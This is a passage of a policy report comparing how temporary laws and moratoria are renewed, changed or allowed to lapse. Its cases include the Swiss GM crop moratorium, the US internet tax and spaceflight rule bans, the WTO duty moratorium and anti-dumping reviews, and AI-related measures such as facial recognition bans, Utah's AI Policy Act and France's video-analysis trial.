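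Swiss legislators had other reasons to renew. Organic farmers and opponents of genetic engineering began organising a popular initiative in 2024, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024). Such an initiative forces a national vote on a constitutional change if it collects enough signatures. Voters had already imposed the moratorium once, so legislators had to take the threat seriously. Food producers also benefit from advertising Swiss products as free of genetic engineering. VLOG, a trade association for such products, welcomed the extension to 2025 as good news for the whole European sector in *Switzerland extends moratorium*.

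Supporters of gene editing have made some progress. The National Council rejected exemptions for it in 2021, but the two chambers then agreed to ask the government for a separate approval system, according to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. If parliament passes that system, it could narrow the moratorium well before 2030.

### The ban on internet access taxes

Some moratoria restrict governments instead of companies. In 1998 Congress barred state and local governments for three years from taxing internet access, and from imposing taxes that discriminated against online commerce or taxed the same online sale more than once. Blocking states from making their own rules through a national law is called pre-emption. Some members of Congress want to do the same with state AI laws.

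Congress had extended the tax moratorium eight times by the end of 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015), and several of the later extensions were short and attached to spending bills. In February 2016, Congress made the ban permanent in a trade bill that passed the Senate 75 to 20 (The Tax Adviser).

The federal moratorium on taxing internet access lapsed twice. The dates in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) show a gap of about five weeks in 2001 and another of 13 months, from November 2003 to December 2004. Congress made the 2004 extension retroactive, so a state that had started taxing internet access during the second gap would have gained little. Congress has also restored expired tax breaks retroactively.

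State and local governments lost the most from renewal. The original law let states that already taxed internet access continue, which gave them less reason to oppose it. The permanent law phased out this exemption. Mazerov (2016) estimated that the six states still using it would lose about $500 million a year, and that 39 other states and Washington, D.C. were giving up as much as $6.5 billion a year in potential taxes.

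The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, argued in *Congress Should End* that Congress should let states tax internet subscriptions. The case for a temporary ban had weakened by 2016, because the internet was no longer a new industry that a badly designed tax might have crippled. But ending the ban would have let states add a tax to most households' internet bills, and members of Congress would have been blamed for a tax whose revenue went to the states.

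### The ban on safety rules for space passengers

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making most rules to protect people on board commercial spacecraft. The ban, known as the "learning period", was meant to last eight years while companies gained experience. Congress has extended it several times, including in a stopgap spending bill in 2023 and in the annual defence bill passed in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) gives the current end date as 1 January 2028, more than 23 years after the ban began.

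Companies must warn passengers of the risks in writing, and the FAA sets some requirements for crew. The agency can also restrict a design or practice that has caused a death or serious injury, or came close to causing one. No passenger has died, but a crew member died in a 2014 test flight.

The regulator and the industry disagree about whether to end the ban. In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety system, and RAND, a research organisation that the FAA had hired for an independent review, recommended letting the ban expire. An FAA advisory committee reported that its spaceflight company members unanimously considered the ban, known as the learning period, "crucial". Congress extended the ban. In April 2025 a second committee found no urgent need for new rules because the industry was still at an early stage.

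Companies were supposed to spend the learning period developing voluntary safety standards, but the GAO found in 2024 that their work on human safety had been slow. Both sides cite this finding. The industry's supporters say regulation should wait for the standards, and critics reply that companies would write them faster if the ban were about to end. The critics' argument is plausible, since a company that expects another extension has little reason to hurry. But very few people have flown on these spacecraft, so the companies may also have had little experience to learn from.

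Congress could have tied the end of the ban to a measure of progress, such as the number of flights. The FAA has suggested some signs that would show the industry is ready, but admits that they don't include specific measurements. Without specific measurements, the industry can describe itself as immature each time the ban is due to expire.

Rules would not take effect as soon as the moratorium expires. The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to publish a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). If the FAA starts work in January 2028, passengers may fly without federal safety rules until about 2033.

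### A worldwide moratorium that lapsed

A similar moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) lapsed despite strong business support. In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as a downloaded film. They renewed the promise at most of their ministerial conferences, held about every two years. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, describes two early lapses, in 1999 and 2003, after conferences collapsed over other matters. Members restored the moratorium both times.

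In the early years, the promise cost governments little because people traded few products online. As digital trade grew, several developing countries began to worry about the revenue they were giving up. In 2022 members set a firm expiry date for the first time, and in 2024 they moved it to March 2026 at the latest.

At the conference that month, the United States wanted an extension to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey would accept only two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to the longer extension. The WTO makes these decisions by consensus, so the two objections were enough to end the moratorium. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had pushed for a permanent moratorium (Icso (2026)).

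Nobody seems to have wanted the moratorium to end immediately, since even Brazil and Turkey proposed two more years. Like the EU's permission to scan messages, it lapsed because its supporters could not agree on the terms. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

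The law firm Hogan Lovells expects little immediate effect, because countries would need time to set up a way to collect the duties and many have promised in other agreements not to charge them. Twenty-three members had also pledged by May not to impose duties on one another. The lapse therefore matters most for trade with countries outside these agreements.

### Five-year reviews of import duties

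A company is "dumping" if it sells goods abroad for less than it charges at home, or less than they cost to make. Governments can respond with an anti-dumping duty, an extra tax on those imports, and can impose a similar duty on imports that a foreign government has subsidised. Until the mid-1990s the United States did not have to check whether old duties were still needed. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such duties, 32 anti-dumping duties from before 1980 were still in force at the end of 1994 without any review of the industries they protected.

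Under WTO rules agreed in 1994, a country must end an anti-dumping duty after five years unless a review finds that it is still needed. *Sunset Reviews*, from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), explains that a duty in the United States stays in place only if two agencies support it. The Commerce Department must find that the dumping or subsidies would probably continue or return, and the USITC must find that American producers would probably be harmed.

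USITC's *Import Injury Investigations Case Statistics (FY 1980-2008)* (2010) counts 705 duties reviewed between 1998 and 2008, of which the agencies ended 47% and kept 53%. USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2008) uses a slightly different count but gives more detail about who took part in the reviews. By September 2008 the agencies had finished 668 of the reviews it covers.

| Type of review | Finished | Duty ended | Share ended |
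|---|---|---|---|
| No American producer responded | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| Short review, usually because few foreign companies responded | 118 | 5 | 4% |
| Full review | 424 | 152 | 36% |
| All | 668 | 283 | 42% |

The Commerce Department ends a duty when no American producer responds to the notice of a review, which happened in almost a fifth of reviews. When producers did respond, the agencies kept 71% of the duties. Opposition also mattered. Duties almost always survived short reviews, but more than a third ended after full reviews, in which foreign companies usually argued against the duties.

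The share of duties that end also depends on how one counts them. The agencies often review duties on the same product from several countries together. If each group counts once, only 23 of 100 full reviews ended every duty in the group. When American producers lost the protection of some duties in a group, they usually kept the others.

Just over half of the duties reviewed in each round survived, so only about a quarter of the original duties were still in force after two rounds. The first round covered 309 duties that were in place before the new rules took effect, and the agencies kept 163 of them (53%). In the second round, about five years later, they kept 81 of the 150 whose reviews had finished (54%).

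The Cato Institute complains that the reviews are biased towards keeping duties. It examined 255 anti-dumping reviews between 1998 and 2005 in which American producers wanted to keep the duty. The Commerce Department found in every one that dumping was likely to continue or return. Under the department's guidelines, a fall in imports after the duty began normally counts as evidence that dumping would return. But a foreign company that stops dumping has to raise its prices and will usually sell less as a result, which makes the test very hard to pass.

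The USITC ended the duty in 61 of those 255 cases, or 24%. Over roughly the same period, Canada ended 47% of the anti-dumping duties it reviewed and the European Union ended 44%. Part of the gap is probably due to a test that producers won in all 255 cases, though differences in the products and industries under review could also explain some of it.

Some duties have lasted for decades. The United States has had duties on hot-rolled steel from India, China and several other countries since 2001, and in 2024 the Commerce Department again found that dumping and subsidies would probably continue without them (Steel Market Update (2024)). Reviews also take time, and the old duty usually stays in force until they finish. *How Long are Five Years?* finds that most of the 21 jurisdictions that make heavy use of anti-dumping duties start the next five-year period only when the review ends.

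The Cato Institute proposed ending every anti-dumping duty after five years. Under the proposal, producers who applied within a year could have the duty restored in 45 days if the USITC made a preliminary finding of harm. They would then have to show that they were being harmed or threatened with harm, instead of asking officials to predict what might happen if the duty ended.

### Who gained from renewal?

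| Measure | Who gained from renewal | How well organised they were | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | People at risk of being shot, police | Moderately, against a stronger gun lobby | Lapsed in 2004 |
| Chemical plant rules | People near plants, some chemical companies | Companies well, neighbours poorly | Lapsed in 2023 |
| New York mining moratorium | People near plants, environmental groups | Moderately, against the mining industry | Lapsed in 2024 |
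| Swiss crop moratorium | Organic farmers, makers of GM-free food | Well, and able to force a national vote | Extended five times, now to 2030 |
| Internet access tax ban | Internet companies and their customers | Companies well | Lapsed twice, made permanent in 2016 |
| Spaceflight rule ban | Spaceflight companies | Well | Extended several times, now to 2028 |
| WTO moratorium on digital duties | Companies that sell online across borders | Well | Lapsed in 2026 |
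| US import duties, producers responded | American producers | Well enough to respond | 71% kept |
| US import duties, no producer responded | American producers, if anyone | Not at all | All ended |

Measures with well-organised beneficiaries mostly survived, while those that mainly protected the general public lapsed. The chemical rules and the WTO moratorium are exceptions. In both, a very small number of opponents could block a renewal that almost everyone else supported.

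Leaving aside the import duties, this sample is seven hand-picked measures, five of them American. Nobody has drawn a random sample of moratoria, and these seven are well known partly because people fought over them, so a different seven could easily show a different pattern. Knowing whether a group won also makes it hard to judge how well organised it was. If the assault weapons ban had survived, the police groups and gun-control campaigners who supported it might look like a powerful coalition.

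The import duties are better evidence, because there are hundreds of them and producers have to decide whether to respond before they know the result. But producers are more likely to respond when a duty is still worth a lot to them, and ending those duties may also do the most harm. Some of the difference between 71% and zero may therefore come from the strength of the producers' case. The agencies also have to apply a legal test and reach a decision, whereas a legislature can let a measure lapse without a vote.

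## What decides whether a measure is renewed, changed or allowed to lapse?

A law with an expiry date ends if legislators do nothing, so somebody has to act to keep it. Legal inertia therefore leads to expiry, although people often blame inertia when a temporary law stays in force for decades.

Eyal-Cohen (2021) argues in *Unintended Legislative Inertia* that temporary laws often build up an "inertial force" of their own. Companies plan around a tax break, accountants learn its rules and trade associations organise to defend it, so switching to another policy becomes harder after each renewal. Social scientists call this path dependence. It helps explain why people want a measure renewed, but they still have to get the renewal through the legislature.

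A few expiring measures continue without a decision to renew them, because an earlier rule made continuation the default. Israel automatically extends laws that are due to end around an election, and American import duties usually stay in force until the agencies finish reviewing them.

### What gets a renewal through

Lobbying by organised beneficiaries is the most obvious reason measures are renewed. In 1997 supporters of the US tax credit for research formed the R&D Credit Coalition, which Eyal-Cohen describes as the first coalition to build its name and agenda around one temporary law. It came to include more than 87 associations and over 1,000 companies, among them Microsoft and Apple. In Kysar's view, legislators also gain from the lobbying.

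Beneficiaries may fight for a law that does little. George Hatsopoulos, who chaired the instrument maker Thermo Electron, said the research credit did not affect his firm's investment decisions, partly because it was small and partly because nobody could count on its renewal. Gersen cites a tax credit for hiring certain workers, which Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But having beneficiaries does not guarantee renewal. Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

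Legislators who have no interest in a measure's beneficiaries may still vote to renew it because they fear being blamed if it lapses. The political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013) that many voters care more about whether the government deals with a problem than about how. An expiry date can create such a problem on a day known in advance. In December 2010, Barack Obama defended extending George W. Bush's tax cuts by saying that Americans' only question was whether Congress would let their taxes go up in January.

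The threat of blame is most effective at getting a measure renewed when many people would feel its loss at once and know who caused it. The threat also has to worry the legislators who can block the renewal. Millions of Americans faced higher premiums when their health insurance credits expired, but the extension still didn't get enough votes in the Senate. With counter-terrorism powers, legislators may fear that voters will blame them for an attack that follows a lapse. This fear would explain many renewals, but its effect is hard to test because legislators who support a power for other reasons will vote the same way.

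Supporters can avoid a direct vote on a renewal by attaching it to a must-pass bill. Congress has also attached renewals to less urgent bills. It put one extension of the research credit in a 1996 law for small businesses, although large technology companies used the credit more. It put another in a 1999 law to help disabled people work. Opponents of the credit would have had to vote against everything else in those laws. When laws are renewed in batches, as in Britain and Hesse, supporters also don't have to defend each one separately.

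### The agenda-setter model

These forces help explain why a renewal passes, but not why it sometimes makes a law stricter or milder. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) offers a bargaining model that can explain both. One person or group, the agenda setter, makes a proposal that everyone else can accept or reject but can't amend. If they reject it, the fallback rule applies.

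Suppose a law's strictness is rated from 0 (no law) to 10 (the strictest possible law), and the current law is at 6. The legislator with the deciding vote prefers 4 and will accept any proposal that is at least as close to 4 as the fallback is.

| | Permanent law at 6 | Same law, expiring to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Result if nothing passes | 6 | 0 |
| Proposals the deciding legislator accepts | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 |
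| Best result for an agenda setter who prefers 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Best result for an agenda setter who prefers 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the law is permanent, a proposal to raise it to 8 fails, because 8 is four points from what the deciding legislator wants and the existing law is only two points away. If the law is about to expire, the alternative is no law, which is also four points away, so the same legislator will accept anything up to 8, assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that people vote yes when indifferent. More generally, if the deciding legislator prefers *m* and the fallback *f* is lower, the agenda setter can pass anything up to 2*m* − *f*.

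An expiry date also helps an opponent who controls the agenda. If the law is permanent, a committee chair who prefers 0 has to propose a change and can lower the law only to 2. If the law is due to expire, the chair can get 0 by refusing to hold a vote. The same clause can thus lead to a stricter law or no law, depending on who controls the agenda.

Attaching the renewal to a spending bill makes it harder still to reject. If the deciding legislator thinks a government shutdown is as bad as moving the law another two points away from what they want, the agenda setter can pass anything up to 10.

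The result also depends on the ban on amendments. If the deciding legislator could amend the proposal, the law would end up at 4 whatever the fallback was. But amendments don't help if a committee chair can prevent a vote.

Romer and Rosenthal applied their model to the sunset bills then before Congress, one of which would have required a new vote on most federal programmes at least every five years. They warned that such laws might strengthen agencies. If committees were too busy to review programmes carefully, an agency that nobody was willing to close could use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger one. For important programmes, they thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better.

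Before 1987, when Oregon voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the fallback budget was often zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the new rule sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

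This is better evidence for the model than most stories about Congress, because the state changed the fallback while schools and voters stayed much the same. But it concerns voters deciding on budgets rather than legislators deciding on restrictions. A school district also reliably wants more money, while the people who control a legislature's agenda may want a law tightened, loosened or ended.

### Testing the explanations

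| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a change exploit the fallback | The phone records reform of 2015, which gained votes once the powers had expired | The PATRIOT Act powers in 2020, which lapsed although both chambers had voted for reforms |
| A gatekeeper blocks a vote | The assault weapons ban, which House leaders refused to take up | The EU's scanning exemption, which lapsed after an open vote |
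| Beneficiaries organise | The research credit, which became permanent | The WTO's moratorium on digital duties, which lapsed despite strong business support |
| Legislators fear blame | Most of the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts, which Congress kept | The health insurance credits, which lapsed |
| A must-pass bill carries the renewal | The ban on safety rules for space passengers | The cyber law, which lapsed when spending bills stalled |
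| Legislators renew laws in batches | Britain's Ballot Act | Britain's controls on Commonwealth immigration, which Labour could easily have left off the list |

The agenda-setter model is easy to fit to a case afterwards, because nobody can observe exactly what each legislator would have accepted. Cases that fit the model therefore support it less than they seem to.

The lapses of 2020 and 2026 fit the model less well, because most of the legislators or governments involved seem to have preferred some version of the measure to none. In the model, an agenda setter who wants a law knows what the others will accept and so never makes an offer that fails. In real negotiations, both sides make offers, have to guess at each other's limits and may hold out too long. A measure can then expire even though nearly everyone wanted to keep it in some form.

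Bargaining also can't explain the import duties that ended because no American producer asked to keep them.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, offer a more favourable theory of sunset clauses. When laws are permanent, whatever legislators agree to today stays in force if they can't agree on a change later. In a recession, for example, both parties might want to spend more, but conservatives may refuse because they expect liberals to block a return to lower spending once the economy recovers. If the extra spending ends on a set date, conservatives can agree to it without weakening their position in the next negotiation. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper show that permanent laws can halt negotiations completely, even between people with very similar preferences, if they care enough about the future.

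Romer and Rosenthal assume that one side controls the proposal, while Dziuda and Loeper assume that two sides choose between two policies and must both agree to any change. Expiry dates may therefore help most when neither side controls the proposal and do the most harm when one side does. Dziuda and Loeper's argument is mathematical, and they do not test it on real legislation.

Expiry dates may also bring change simply by getting a law onto a crowded agenda. In *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points*, Adler and Wilkerson (2013) quote a Senate committee staffer who said, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation." According to a University of Colorado article, *Congress works better than many think, new research shows* (2012), Adler and Wilkerson found that a programme's expiry was the best predictor of when Congress would make big changes to it.

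An expiry date can predict when a law will be changed without causing the change. Lobbyists and legislators know the dates years ahead, so they may delay changes that they would otherwise have made sooner. Adler and Wilkerson point out that Congress has had less success reforming immigration and energy policy, which have no regular schedule, but immigration is also unusually divisive. Many federal programmes keep their funding after their authorisation expires, so a scheduled date might prompt reform even without a serious threat of lapse.

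### Who may extend a measure, and for how long

Some of the best evidence on the design of sunset clauses concerns who may extend the measure. US presidents can renew national emergencies alone, and they have let very few lapse. By contrast, Pennsylvania's opioid emergency lapsed soon after voters gave the legislature the power to decide on extensions.

The number of votes needed can also decide the result, as it did with the health insurance credits and the WTO moratorium. Dziuda and Loeper favour combining expiry dates with a simple majority. They argue from theory that one legislator in the middle can then decide each vote, and has no reason to reject a good policy now to protect a bargaining position later.

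There is less evidence on how long a measure should last. Renewal terms vary widely even within one type of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes in the Purposes and Frequency of Authorizations of Appropriations* describes some federal authorisations as annual and others as typically lasting two to five years.

Shorter terms create more chances for a lapse, but they can also make renewal routine. To last ten years, a law with a five-year term needs one renewal, while a law with a one-year term needs nine. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the five-year law has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and the one-year law has a 39% chance. But if annual renewal becomes so habitual that it has a 99% chance each time, the one-year law's chance of lasting ten years rises to 91%, and the shorter term no longer helps the law's opponents. Britain renewed the Ballot Act every year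 for decades, while the assault weapons ban lapsed at its first expiry date after ten years. Those laws differed in many other ways, so comparing them does not show which length is better.

Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because people tend to overestimate a danger after a vivid event. An expiry date lets legislators respond at once and decide later whether to make the response permanent. That is a reason to choose a term long enough for fear to fade and evidence to accumulate. Waiting may not be enough, though, since Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent more than four years after the 2001 attacks.

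### Reviews and conditional sunsets

The evidence that independent reviews prevent careless renewal is mixed. American states that spent more staff time on reviews tended to end more agencies, but the extra time may not have been the reason. Even a good review has no effect if legislators ignore it, as Congress ignored the evidence on the hiring credit.

Expiry dates can distort the evidence that a review collects. If a legislature cuts a tax on investment gains for two years, investors may rush to sell before the cut ends, which makes the cut look more effective than a permanent one would be. If it imposes a costly rule for two years, companies may wait for the rule to expire instead of changing how they work, which makes the rule look useless. Gersen warns that legislators could therefore renew bad laws and let good ones lapse. He expects them to get better information from outside sources,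 such as scientific research done before the law expires. His argument is about incentives, and he does not measure the size of the distortion.

A conditional sunset can make the result of a review binding. The law can be written to end unless an agency certifies that it has worked, or to continue unless the agency finds that it has failed. The wording matters most when the agency is late, because delay ends the first kind of law but leaves the second in force. Under the New York bill on cryptocurrency mining, delay would prolong the pause. A drafter could limit this by adding a final date on which the pause ends unless legislators vote to extend it.

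Underhill and Ayres measured public support for laws with conditional sunsets, but not whether such laws survive. US import duties that end unless two agencies find them still necessary are better evidence on survival. The agencies ended almost half of the duties they reviewed in the first decade.

The result still depends on the test. If the Commerce Department's test had been easier for foreign companies to pass, more duties would probably have ended.

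Dziuda and Loeper suggest tying the fallback to economic conditions when the same kinds of shock recur. Extra unemployment benefits, for instance, could start when unemployment rose above 7% and stop when it fell below 5%, with no vote on renewal. They point out that many countries already link benefits to inflation or life expectancy. This works only if a published figure measures the problem well. No such figure exists for the threat of terrorism, so legislators would have to let officials judge whether the condition had been met.

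### Transition clauses, stopgaps and separate votes

A transition clause softens the effect of a lapse, which protects people who relied on the law but also reduces the pressure to replace it. Surveillance under Section 702 could continue for about nine months after the lapse, so legislators who wanted reforms could reject a renewal without ending the programme immediately. In the model, the law stays at 6 during those months.

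However, legislators do not always restore a measure that ends suddenly. The security rules for chemical plants ended all at once in 2023, and Congress still has not restored them. These two cases differ in too many ways to show how a transition clause affects the odds of renewal.

A lapse can also be less frightening when a milder law takes over, as was probably the case when Britain's limit on detention without charge returned to 14 days. Legislators who want a measure to end on time could therefore keep a weaker permanent law to fall back on. Evidence from Oregon's school budgets supports the idea that a fallback like this makes threats less effective, but it doesn't show how the fallback affects the chance of a lapse.

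Legislatures often avoid a decision by passing stopgap extensions. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* notes that Congress extended the farm bill, which covers food assistance and farm subsidies, each year after it expired in 2023. Legis1, a website about Congress, cites a Congressional Research Service finding that every major transport law since 1991 needed extensions before Congress passed its successor.

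Adler proposes limiting how long a programme can run on stopgap funding before it has to shut down. A related bill, described by a member of Congress to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, would use annual spending cuts to make Congress either renew or end programmes whose authorisation had expired. Neither proposal comes with evidence that it would work. Harsher consequences for non-renewal would also strengthen whoever controls the renewal, as Romer and Rosenthal warned. Congress could also waive the limit, just as it waives its rule against funding programmes whose authorisation has expired.

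Stopgap extensions can also be useful. Two short extensions of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers led to new safeguards in 2006, but three more between 2009 and 2011 led only to a four-year renewal without changes. A ban on stopgaps might have prevented the negotiations that led to the 2006 safeguards, even if it also avoided the later delays.

Requiring a separate vote on each renewal would stop legislators from hiding an unpopular measure in a spending bill. It could also protect a popular one, since a separate bill for the cyber law would not have failed just because Congress couldn't agree on a budget. The outcome should therefore better reflect what legislators think of the measure itself, whether that makes renewal more or less likely. Texas requires a separate bill for each agency, but no study has compared its results with those of an otherwise similar state that bundles renewals.

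Even when a measure gets a separate vote, the leaders who set the agenda can still make members choose between the leaders' bill and nothing. Members also need the right to propose amendments, and a way to force a vote if a committee chair refuses to hold one. In 2024, for example, the House voted on adding a warrant rule to Section 702. Without that vote, members who wanted both the surveillance and the rule would have had to accept the renewal as written or risk a lapse.

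## What has happened to AI rules that carry an expiry date?

Most AI laws are too new to have reached an expiry date, but a few have. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed in 2023 and has not returned. Italy has extended its moratorium on facial recognition in public places to the end of 2027. Utah renewed its AI disclosure law but narrowed it, and France has extended and widened a police trial of video-analysis software. The US Congress has rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and some members have since drafted a three-year version.

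### California's body-camera ban

In 2019 California Assembly member Phil Ting introduced a bill to stop police from using facial recognition software with body cameras and handheld devices. The state Senate made the ban temporary before passing it. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that wants states to resist federal power, senators first set an end date of 1 January 2027 and then brought it forward to 1 January 2023. Under the original date, the ban would still be in force today, with less than a month left.

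In 2022, state senator Steven Bradford proposed making the ban permanent. ACLU California Action, the state lobbying arm of a civil liberties group, argued that body cameras produce blurred, wide-angle images that make false matches more likely. The bill failed, and the ban lapsed on schedule.

Six weeks later, Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to restore the ban until 2027. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's purpose as being to "continue a moratorium", but the moratorium had already ended. The Tenth Amendment Center (2023) reported that two committees had approved the bill by the end of April, but ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists it as inactive.

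The end date probably decided the outcome, because a legislature that would not renew the ban might not have voted to repeal a permanent one. But lawmakers can also weaken restrictions that have no end date. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without specific legal authority, then authorised it with conditions the next year. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022.

The lapse may have changed little at first. Axon, the largest maker of body cameras, had rejected facial recognition for its products because of possible errors and abuse, according to Wilson's bill (California Legislature, *CA AB1034*). But a company can change such a policy without asking legislators, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

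### New York's ban in schools

New York State set a more cautious end date. In December 2020 it barred schools from buying or using facial recognition and other biometric technology until July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner allowed the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner first had to consider a study by the state's technology office.

The study did not appear until August 2023, but the ban stayed in force because of the words "whichever came later". In September the commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in schools with no end date and let school districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers.

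New York's study of cryptocurrency mining was also late, but that moratorium had a fixed end date and lapsed before the study was finished. The results differed largely because of how the two laws were worded. The school ban would have lasted indefinitely if the study had never appeared, so the officials responsible for the study and the decision controlled how long it lasted.

### Italy's moratorium

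Italy suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places in December 2021, at first until the end of 2023 and then until the end of 2025. In early 2026 parliament moved the date to 31 December 2027 in the "Milleproroghe" ("a thousand extensions"), a decree that Italian governments issue almost every year to postpone deadlines. A dossier from the Italian Senate lists the extension beside provisions on migrant reception centres, volunteer firefighters and deputy town clerks.

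The moratorium seems to have lapsed for about two months before Parliament extended it. Parliament did so while converting the decree into permanent law. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of rights groups that had pressed for the extension, said on 12 March that final approval had come in the previous few weeks. Without an extension, facial recognition on recorded footage would have fallen under general data protection law, which requires a risk assessment but does not ban shops from installing the cameras.

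The rules are much stricter for businesses than for the police. A cinema or supermarket cannot install facial recognition. Police can use it on recorded footage if the data protection authority approves, but courts and prosecutors don't need that approval. The coalition says police secrecy makes it hard to check what officers do.

Parliament could also end the moratorium early by passing a comprehensive law on the subject. The government has already written rules for the police. Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a draft decree from June 2026, covers recorded footage and would also let police identify people in real time to prevent a terrorist attack or find a missing person. Each authorisation for real-time use would last up to 15 days and could be extended.

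EU law bans most real-time identification in public places, and a country can use the exceptions only after passing its own law. After a warning from the European Commission, Italy's cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August that would require both a prosecutor and a judge to examine requests, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale il decreto del Governo tarda* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government had still not formally adopted it. If the government adopts the decree, the moratorium could in practice end for the police before its expiry date but still apply to shops.

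### Utah's disclosure law

Utah's AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It requires people in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, to tell clients when they are dealing with generative AI rather than a human. It also created a state AI office that can temporarily relax rules for companies testing new products.

Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) extended the act to 1 July 2027 and made no other changes. Legislators made their substantive changes in a separate bill, which narrowed the disclosure duty. For licensed professionals, the duty now applies mainly to high-risk uses, such as giving medical or financial advice. Law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), treats the narrowing as more important than the extension.

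Legislators had only about a year to see how the act worked, so they may have been responding more to companies' complaints than to evidence of its effects. The narrower law also gives companies less reason to fight a second renewal. Utah's legislature holds a short regular session early each year, so the 2027 session is the last before the act expires.

### Local pauses on data centres

Local governments have also paused construction of data centres, which house the computers used for AI and other online services. In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new ones for up to a year. They let building resume in 2020, with limits on where data centres could go and how much power they could use.

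Many American counties adopted similar pauses in 2025 and 2026, usually for a few months to a year, to give planners time to write zoning rules. A pause that ends on time may have served its purpose, and counting it simply as a lapse would be misleading if the replacement rules are nearly as strict.

### France's video surveillance trial

In France, the expiry date applies to a power of the state, so police have to stop using the AI if parliament does nothing. A law of 19 May 2023 let them test software that scans camera footage for things such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The law excluded facial recognition. The government wanted the software for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but the trial also covered other large events and ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

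Shortly before that date, parliament added an extension of the trial to a bill on transport security. American legislators often extend expiring measures by attaching them to unrelated bills, but the French constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the bill it amends. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council found no such link, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to it. The trial had already expired, so the police lost the power.

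The French parliament brought the software trial back in early 2026, until the end of 2027, in a law preparing for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. A speaker in a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, said the first trial had been too short to show what the software could do. The speaker added that an experiment should not go on forever and that parliament would have to evaluate it.

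Within months the government proposed another extension, to the end of 2030, in a security bill known as Ripost. The committee deleted the extension by adopting *Amendement N°CL513* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). The government restored it with an amendment before the full Assemblée nationale, where Green deputies tried to keep the 2027 date. They wrote in a proposed change to the government's text that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked (Assemblée nationale). Another deputy, Paul Molac, had objected in *Amendement N°CL268* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) that the trial had only just been renewed and that the evaluation of its use at the Olympics was very mixed.

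The bill passed in July with the 2030 date. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). Parliament renewed the trial more than 16 months before it was due to expire, too soon to learn much from the previous renewal.

The new law also widens the trial. Police could at first use the software only around one-off events, such as concerts and football matches. They can now also use it around public buildings at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time while the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) argues that this could make the surveillance almost permanent, and that calling it an experiment has let governments introduce it in small steps without a proper debate. The group campaigns against the software, but the dates support its account.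 A trial that was to last less than two years may now run for more than seven, with a gap.

The mixed results did not settle the argument. Supporters could say the software needed a longer test, and critics could say a system with no proven benefit should be switched off. Parliament had not said in advance what result would count as a failure.

The Assemblée nationale has since approved a similar experiment for shops that want to detect theft. Its February 2026 text, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse*, would end the experiment on 31 December 2027. The bill has stalled, and negotiators kept the measure out of the Ripost law. Even if parliament passed it now, shops would have only about a year to use the software, which would give legislators an easy reason to extend the experiment.

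| Measure | Expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's body-camera ban | 1 January 2023 | Lapsed for good, so far |
| New York's school ban | July 2022 or later | Facial recognition ban made permanent in 2023, other limits ended |
| Italy's moratorium | End of 2023 | Renewed unchanged |
| Italy's moratorium | End of 2025 | Apparently lapsed for about two months, then revived to the end of 2027 |
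| Utah's AI Policy Act | May 2025 | Renewed narrower, to July 2027 |
| France's video trial | 31 March 2025 | Lapsed, then revived in 2026 to the end of 2027 |
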